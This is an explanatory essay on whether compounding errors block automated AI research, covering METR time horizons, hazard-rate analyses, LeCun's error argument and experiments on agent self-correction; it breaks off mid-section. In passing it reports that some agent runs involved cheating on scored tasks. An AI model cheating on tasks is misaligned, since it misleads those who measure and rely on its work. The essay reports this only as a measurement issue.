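# Can AI research be automated if one wrong step can spoil a long chain of work?

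## What is the argument, and what is the reply to it?

AI research means building better artificial intelligence systems and finding out how existing ones behave. Much of it now concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write prose, computer code and commands to other programs. The companies that make these models also use them for part of the research. People disagree about whether the models could do all of it without people. One of the main objections is that research is long, its later parts rest on its earlier parts, and the models still get a fair share of things wrong.

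A typical project repeats the same steps. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn better if its training text contained fewer duplicate documents. She writes code that removes the duplicates, trains one small model on the cleaned text and another on the original, and scores both on the same test. Then she has to judge whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce, and whether the cleaning or some other change caused it. Her answer determines what she tests next, perhaps whether the effect holds for a larger model, and she starts again.

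AI systems already do much of the coding in this loop. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) reports that the vast majority of the people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly use them to write tests and check the code too. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, so he is not a neutral observer. The rest of the loop is harder to automate because choosing the question, designing the experiment, interpreting the result and knowing when to stop all take research judgement.

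The kind of AI system that might take over the whole research loop is an agent, a language model that repeatedly uses tools to act and sees the results. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and helper agents is called its scaffold. An agent can be useful without replacing anyone. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that, for now, combining people and AI is a better way to speed up research than waiting for AI to manage whole projects. The argument about mistakes is about the more ambitious case, where nobody is there to catch them.

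METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a figure called the time horizon to describe how long a task an agent can manage. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, usually by timing people. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates, which fall as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents that solve a task are usually much faster than people, as Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*.

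The horizon shrinks when the required success rate goes up. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* puts the horizon of the best models of its day at one hour for a 50% success rate and around 15 minutes for 80%. The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

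### The case for more reliability

Sceptics of full automation think that success rates of 50% or 80% are far too low. Their argument took its current form around the end of 2025, and its worked example is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI announced that November in *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025). METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 40 minutes, which means it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. If the research requires two such tasks, the chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and a third task lowers it to 12.5%. With an 80% success rate per task, the chance of completing all three is still only 51%. At 99.9%, the chance of completing two is about 99.8%, and the sceptics think research without a person becomes realistic at around that level. They would like METR to report a 99.9% horizon alongside the 50% and 80% ones.

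Multiplying the success rates treats the tasks as independent, and the sceptics concede that they are not. An agent that gets the first task right is probably working in an area it knows, so it is more likely to get the second right too. The chance of completing both is then somewhere between 25% and 50%, so adding a second task still raises the risk of failure, but by less than the multiplication implies.

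They compare research with self-driving, where they say engineers have more or less solved each component but still can't combine them into a dependable product. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's autonomous-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, has said something similar. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* quotes him as saying that self-driving cars are "nowhere near done" and that cars with an empty driver's seat rely on remote human operators more than one might expect. If he is right, people still correct some of the cars' errors remotely.

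The more interesting part of the argument is about what a researcher has reason to believe. Some sceptics describe a "chain of causality", in which a researcher who is confident that task A is right can explore further from it. She finds B and then C, which turns out to be interesting. Because she trusts all three, she can also reason backwards that the type of network she chose in A and the training settings she chose in B together produced C, and this gives her an idea for D. If D fails, she learns something about D because she trusts the steps before it.

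All of this fails if A was wrong and she does not know it. In the example of the duplicate documents, the cleaning script might accidentally let some of the test questions into the training text. The model trained on that text would score higher, no error message would appear, and the result would look like a modest success. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces a plausible result and no warning. She would then spend every following experiment trying to explain an improvement that never happened, and so lose much more than one task's work.

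Sceptics also ask why, if reliability matters so little, agents that already completed many tasks 80% of the time were not producing research breakthroughs. One sceptic reports that attempts at unattended research with the models of late 2025 failed right away. This anecdote supports the theory less than it seems to, because compounding errors should ruin a project late, after several good steps. Failure at the start suggests that the agent was bad at the first step, perhaps because it lacked research judgement. An 80% success rate on METR's tasks also doesn't imply 80% on the tasks of a research project, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with a way to grade the answer.

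### The reply

Most machine-learning experiments fail even when good researchers run them, because the idea does not work or the difference is too small to see. Defenders of automation start from this and add that the value of experiments has a long tail, meaning that a few are valuable enough to make up for all the others. If one idea in fifty works, an agent that botches a fifth of its runs needs about 62 runs on average to find a success, compared with 50 for a perfect worker, so its errors slow the research but do not prevent it.

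The defenders also say that failed machine-learning experiments usually do little harm, and that high reliability is necessary only where failure is bound to cause serious harm or loss. A surgeon's slip can kill someone, but an experiment can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a fixed budget of computing power, and whoever is in charge can shut it down when it uses too much. They therefore consider self-driving the wrong comparison, since a car's crashes can't be discarded the way failed experiments can.

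The long tail is a guess, and the defenders present it as one. They have not measured how the results of experiments are distributed, and evidence of a thin tail would make them somewhat less confident. The reply also assumes that a botched run looks like a failure. If 2% of runs instead produced a false success like the one in the duplicates example, and one run in fifty produced a real success, half of the apparent discoveries would be false. The same rate of silent errors would do more damage if real successes were rarer.

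The two sides come closest to agreeing on when reliability matters. If good ideas take only a few steps to reach, an agent can try many of them in parallel, and low reliability is fine. If a result requires four or more innovations, each built on the last, reliability matters a great deal. The defenders grant this, and the sceptics reply that this is exactly their claim, because they believe AI research necessarily involves such long chains. They say that if a major breakthrough took five hours of work, one could run many agents in parallel and see what they produced, which is part of why models do so well at mathematical olympiads.

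A different objection is to the 99.9% figure. At a fine enough grain, the task people can do with that reliability takes about 0.2 seconds, the time needed to press one key, because few typists are more than 99.9% accurate. People still write long, correct documents because they see their typos and fix them, so they don't need a low error rate per keystroke. By the same reasoning, a low error rate per research task may not be necessary either. A sceptic might reply that the analogy needs a little care, because a wrong conclusion is not visible the way a typo on the screen is.

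The benchmarks that existed at the time also could not provide the measurement that the sceptics ask for. Kwa estimates that even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% were broken or unfair, the best possible score would be 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. He also doubts the 80% figure, because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. As a result, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. But quite a lot of research looks hard to verify, and Kwa accepts that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, namely those where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify.

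The sceptics concede that if time horizons keep growing until a single task covers, say, a week of human work, there is no longer any need to multiply probabilities, since one can run many week-long attempts in parallel and see which works. But they predict that measured horizons will level off before they reach full research, at least at the reliability that models had when the sceptics wrote. This prediction makes the argument testable. A week of work is itself a chain of many smaller steps, so an agent that completes week-long tasks must either make few serious mistakes or recover from them. It is still unclear whether success on METR's tidy tasks would carry over to research.

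### Two older versions

The worry about compounding errors is older than agents. Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, applied it to the way language models write, one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) lets e stand for the probability that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time. He concluded that such models "are doomed" without a major redesign. In posts reproduced in the Japanese note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can make e smaller but held that it cannot eliminate the problem. The formula requires errors to be independent, a condition stated in a version of the slide that PPC Land's *LeCun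 calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes. LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but objects that it is an open question whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun's slides also listed tool use among the things language models are not good for, a claim that has held up poorly now that people write software through agents that work by using tools.

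*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) makes an economic version of this argument. It begins with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer models a product that takes n tasks. Each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average, and expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. A q of 0.95 can mean either a 5% chance of ruining the whole product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. The model assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality within one chain, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. The sceptics' case applies the same reasoning to AI agents.

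Kremer also leaves room for the reply. Firms in his model can copy the whole chain as often as they like. In a variant where the tasks happen in sequence, workers detect mistakes and stop work on spoiled items. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. The best workers go last in this variant, because a late mistake destroys more valuable material. Checking works only if the checker can see the mistake, and a silent error in research goes unnoticed.

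The dispute therefore turns on four questions, none of which algebra can settle:

1. Do agents repair their mistakes, that is, notice them and remove their effects before the work ends? If they usually do, multiplying the success rates of single tasks gives far too gloomy an answer.
2. Are there cheap checks? A check is any test that accepts or rejects a result, such as a unit test (a small program that tests a piece of code), a benchmark score, a replication or a reviewer. A hundred parallel attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one worked.
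3. Do repeated attempts fail for the same reason? If they share a blind spot, their failures are correlated, and the hundredth attempt may add almost nothing to the first.
4. How deep is AI research? Perhaps most progress comes from many shallow experiments, and perhaps it comes from long chains in which each result has to be right before the next one means anything.

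## How fast does success fall as the chain gets longer?

Suppose an agent never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step ruins everything after it. Let p be the step success rate, the probability that the agent gets a step right given that it got the earlier ones right, and suppose p is the same for every step. A chain of N steps then succeeds with probability pᴺ, which is LeCun's formula for language models with p in place of 1 − e.

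The formula also gives the longest chain that the agent can finish with some chosen probability s. Set pᴺ equal to s and take logarithms, and N × ln p = ln s, so N = ln s / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this N the horizon length. In steps, it comes out roughly as follows:

| Step success rate | 50% chance of finishing | 80% chance | 99% chance |
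|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each extra nine in the step success rate p, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets the agent complete a chain about ten times longer with the same chance of success. When errors are rare, ln p is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

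LeCun took this algebra as grounds for pessimism, but Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from it. To finish a chain half the time, an agent needs a step success rate of 50% for one step, 71% for two, 84% for four, 92% for eight, 96% for sixteen and 98% for thirty-two. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2 while the length doubles every time, so someone who watched only the single-step score would think progress was slowing. Sinha and colleagues' reading is better because the formula allows the step success rate to rise, though it gives no reason to expect that it will.

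By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each task right 93.3% of the time has an even chance of finishing a chain of ten tasks, and 99.3% gives it an even chance of finishing a hundred. It needs the sceptics' figure of 99.9% only if research is nearly 700 tasks deep, or if it must have a 99% chance of getting through ten tasks in a row. Requiring a 99% chance of success makes sense for a bridge but less sense for a research project, where an even chance of a major result would be well worth the effort.

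Sinha and colleagues assume a constant p only for this calculation. In their experiments, models became less accurate as a task went on, so p was not constant.

### From steps to human time

Nobody can say how many steps a real task contains, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Work counts as a single task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems is one example. METR's long tasks are therefore roughly the kind of chain that sceptics worry about.

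Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the measurement works. METR has 228 tasks, each with a program that scores the answer. Professionals make about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it could not get enough usable times, and an expert's value stands in for them. The agent then makes several attempts at every task (six, on METR's page), and METR fits a curve to the results:

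success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t / h)^β equals 1/4. If β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. So once METR has estimated h and β, the curve gives a horizon for any success rate, including rates for which there is almost no data.

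METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because, as Kwa noted, it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable guess about growth, but it leaves open how long the 99% horizon is now.

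The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for agents with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. They estimate that extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This fits poorly with the simplest model of a chain, in which a 30-minute task should give an agent ten times as many chances to fail as a 3-minute one. Human time seems to be a fairly poor measure of the number of steps, at least for short tasks.

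### Have the horizons levelled off?

By early 2026 the best agents were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to measure their limits. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, so it is safer to treat this figure as a lower bound. The model's 80% horizon was much shorter, at 4 hours on METR's chart, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

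Errors in the human times distort both figures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that these errors would generally make 80% horizons too low and, for the most capable models, 50% horizons too high. One correction would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The horizons also depend on how METR counts runs in which the agent cheated.

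METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and it found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both numbers are third-hand, since Faisal got them from The Information's coverage. A figure this far beyond the earlier ones probably also has a wide margin of error.

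Even so, it bears on the sceptics' prediction that horizons would level off before agents could do full research. When the sceptics made that prediction, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours and 40 minutes. METR later enlarged its collection of tasks, and its estimates shifted somewhat (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Ruiqi Zhao, a data scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, fitted the curve to the enlarged collection and got 5 hours and 36 minutes for the same model (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). If a work week is 40 hours, horizons have grown about sevenfold from Zhao's figure in a year. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again since then, but it shows no obvious plateau.

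The sceptics said they would stop multiplying the success probabilities of each step once models could complete week-long tasks. Models seem to have reached that length on METR's automatically scored tasks, but they may not have in research, because somebody still has to identify which of many attempts worked. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful.

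Agents seem to do worse on work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that they reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Success is still growing, though more slowly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks with automatic scores, the predicted plateau has not appeared so far. The evidence on messier work is thinner, and the sceptics could still be right that progress will stall short of full research.

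### Does the risk of failure change along the way?

A horizon is one point on the success curve. The shape of the rest of the curve might show whether errors are fatal, and three people have tried to interpret it in the past two years.

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made the first attempt to answer this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed yet. Ord proposed that this rate is constant for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

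This is pᴺ again, with minutes in place of steps. In Ord's version, nobody needs to decide what a step is, because one 60-minute task and six 10-minute tasks in a row have the same chance of success. His model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since an agent with an 80% success rate on one stretch of work gets through three equal stretches in a row about half the time.

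For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, not a third, but Ord considered that close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks where failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This was probably the best empirical support for the argument about fatal errors.

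A constant hazard rate fitted METR's results for people less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

The other mismatch with Ord's rule came with newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about an eleventh as long. Ord's rule would have given an 80% horizon of an hour and a half.

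In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve, in which the success rate is exp(−(t / c)^k). Here c sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k = 1, which gives Ord's curve, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton got a k below 1 for every model he looked at, and about 0.37 for people.

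Ord changed his mind within weeks because every model's k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits better. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably do not have a half-life. He put the typical k at about 0.6 and noted that it had barely changed over the years, while the overall hazard had fallen.

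If Hamilton's reading were right, it would strengthen the case for automation. An agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it had understood the problem by then or was fixing its mistakes along the way. Errors would not accumulate as sceptics describe.

### What a mixture of tasks can hide

Zhao's November 2026 paper shows that the curve cannot support this reading. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than following one task through its first, second and third hour, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

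Imagine that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, at every length. On easy tasks the agent has a 5% chance of failing in each hour, and on hard ones it has a 50% chance. Neither number ever changes. The last column shows the hazard that an analyst would infer from the overall success rates alone:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
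|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 3 hours | 86% | 12.5% | 49.1% | 14.8% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 43.9% | 10.7% |

The hazard seems to fall by more than half only because the hard tasks drop out. By the fourth hour, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, where the hazard was low from the start.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can even make a rising hazard appear to fall. If the hourly hazard rises from 4% to 7% on the easy tasks and from 50% to 65% on the hard ones, the apparent hazard still falls from 27% to 12.5%. Zhao proves more generally that no curve of METR's type or Hamilton's, however precisely measured, could rule out a hazard that increases within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper but did not mention it when he accepted Hamilton's result.

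Real tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. METR says that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. In October, according to OpenAI's internal figures, its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. If the hazard were constant and the tasks equally hard, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, reducing it to about 21%. Here too, the agents may become less likely to fail as they go, or some of the tasks may just be easy.

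Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within a task, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of a comparable two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long run does. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty. In the table, the chance of succeeding twice on the same one-hour task is 90% for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones. The average is 57.6%, the same as the success rate for a single run at two hours.

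One can test whether the hazard rises or falls within a task by comparing how often two one-hour runs both succeed with the success rates of single tasks of different lengths. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a task is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are more likely to both succeed than one two-hour run is to succeed. Their joint success rate then matches that of a single task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, it matches that of a task longer than two hours.

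Zhao applied the method to the results of individual runs that METR has published for two versions of its task collection. Across hundreds of variations in the analysis, none of the 95% intervals that he counts as evidence clearly showed a falling hazard. He describes this as a failure to find a decline, not proof that there is none.

The strongest models show signs of a rising hazard. In the older version, the interval indicated a rise for all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. For GPT-5, completing a one-hour task twice was about as hard as completing a 1.2-hour task once (interval 1.1 to 1.4). With a constant hazard, it would have been as hard as completing a 2-hour task once.

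The newer version gave a more fragile result. Nine of its ten strongest models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. He suggests possible explanations, such as a different mix of tasks or errors in the recorded times, but has not confirmed any. A result that disappears on the better-measured tasks should not carry much weight, though having fewer tasks also makes a real effect harder to detect.

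The method also needs assumptions that METR's data cannot check. Zhao's main ones are these:

- Two runs of a task succeed or fail independently, once one allows for how difficult the task is. If an outage spoiled several runs at once, the hazard would wrongly seem to rise. Zhao tries to guard against this by comparing runs that METR started at different times.
- Difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.
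- METR did not choose which tasks to run again, or which runs to discard, in a way that depended on the results.
- METR's formula describes the average success rates correctly.
- A one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption may be the weakest. Without it, Zhao's result would mean only that the difficulty of a task grows faster than the time a person needs for it, which has nothing to do with errors piling up. The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics, code and drafting, and says he checked the proofs and results himself. The paper's data stop well before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

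Still, the paper's negative claim depends on very little of this, and the table of easy and hard tasks is enough to show that it is right. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that agents recover from their mistakes. Ord's earlier fit doesn't show that mistakes are fatal either, because agents that repair some errors and miss others could produce the same curve. To settle the question, researchers would have to watch agents do the same task at several lengths, or plant mistakes in their work and see what happens, as Zhao recommends.

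The longer horizons do show that errors that make a task fail have become much rarer per hour of human work. On Ord's constant-hazard model, an increase from 59 minutes to 16 hours means that the rate of these errors fell about sixteenfold. Agents might be making fewer serious mistakes or catching more of them, and the success curve looks the same either way.

### Why estimates of the 99% horizon disagree

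The choice of curve greatly affects the 99% horizon, which is the figure sceptics ask for. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

A made-up agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours shows how the disagreement arises:

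| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |

The last two curves are hard to tell apart at 80%, where METR has data, yet their 99% horizons differ almost fourfold. From the top of the table to the bottom, the 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. For short tasks, the failure rate on all these curves is roughly a power of the task's length, so a modest error in the exponent causes a very large error in the 99% horizon. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold requires a task about 170 times shorter if the exponent is 0.9, and about 2,150 times shorter if it is 0.6.

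Extending the fitted curves of real models to high success rates can give absurd results. In Zhao's fits, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 664 minutes, about three times the 218 minutes of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but its curve is flatter. Extending both curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 2 minutes and 16 seconds for Gemini and about 20 seconds for Claude. The flatter curve is much more likely to come from noise and a shortage of tasks that are too hard for Claude than from the stronger model being less reliable on trivial tasks. The 80% horizons are also uncertain. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed them by about a factor of ten.

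The choice of curve affects estimates of when agents will become reliable less than estimates of how reliable they are today, provided that horizons keep growing exponentially and the curves keep their shape. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of just over six doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about 22 months after they reached 50%. With the Weibull curve and k = 0.6, the delay would be about three years. For the 99.9% reliability that the sceptics have in mind, the delay would be just under three years with a constant hazard and just under five with the Weibull curve.

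## Can agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

Researchers have to examine the steps within a run to tell whether an agent repairs its mistakes, because success curves cannot show this. Some have planted mistakes in a model's work and watched what it did next. Others have read recorded runs step by step to find where each one went wrong.

### What repair does to the arithmetic

Under the formula pᴺ, the first mistake ends the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model that allows for repair. At any moment a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an uncorrected mistake but is still going, and a failed run cannot recover. On each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

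Suppose that q is 1%, b is 20% and the task takes 500 steps. These numbers are invented to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured them in an agent. The results depend heavily on r:

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Share of mistakes repaired | Runs that have not failed after 500 steps | Runs that end clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

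A contaminated run is eventually either repaired or fails, and the share that fails before being repaired is b / (r + b). The long-run hazard rate is therefore roughly q × b / (r + b), or 1%, 0.5% and 0.2% per step in the three rows. Repairing 80% of mistakes has about the same effect as making a fifth as many. With 90% of its mistakes repaired, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would do about as well as one that gets 99.9% right and never repairs anything.

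In the table, almost every run that reaches the end is also clean, because with b at 20% a mistake soon gets fixed or ends the run. A silent error gives the agent little reason to repair it and is also unlikely to stop the run. If r is zero and b is only 0.1%, about 67% of runs last all 500 steps, but still only 0.7% end clean, and the other runs that finish have a wrong result. Counting only the runs that broke down would make this agent look far more reliable than the one in the first row, although the two produce clean work equally rarely.

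The probabilities in the model are also constant, so a contaminated run is no worse after a hundred steps than after one. Experiments suggest that this assumption is too optimistic for some language models.

### Do old mistakes cause new ones?

Sinha and colleagues studied this with a simple task that required no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model never had to decide what to do next or know anything beyond the list, so its failures came from execution, meaning carrying out a plan.

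The first tests used open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which were told to answer directly, without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a constant 99% success rate per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

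Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. This might have been because the conversation was getting longer, or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues showed each model an altered record of its earlier answers, in which they controlled the share that were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

With a fully correct history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, and making them larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely next text will follow a history full of errors with another error.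 Because the researchers planted the earlier errors, a hard stretch of the task cannot explain both those errors and the new ones.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their earlier mistakes no longer made new ones more likely. They were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This doesn't show that the models repaired their mistakes, because the test counts a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong.

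Reasoning also greatly lengthened the chains that models could complete in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If any single error ruined the final answer, GPT-5 would have needed to get about 99.99% of steps right. These models date from 2025 and the steps are trivial, but the result is evidence against the view that language models cannot complete long chains at all.

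Telling a model to check itself worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary, the Gemma models improved at first. Then the extra text filled their context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting older turns from the history helped much more, but only because the task requires just the latest total. A research agent that deleted its old results would lose the record it needs for later work.

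The adding task gives an agent no error messages or other feedback from its environment when something goes wrong. For more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues could only check failed runs, annotated by others, for agents repeating their own earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appears in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. They admit that deciding whether a given step on such tasks is correct takes judgement.

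### How often do agents recover in real work?

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how often agents repair their own mistakes. They collected 2,518 runs by agents using Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. The tasks were fixing software, working in a computer's command line and analysing biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any route to a solution.

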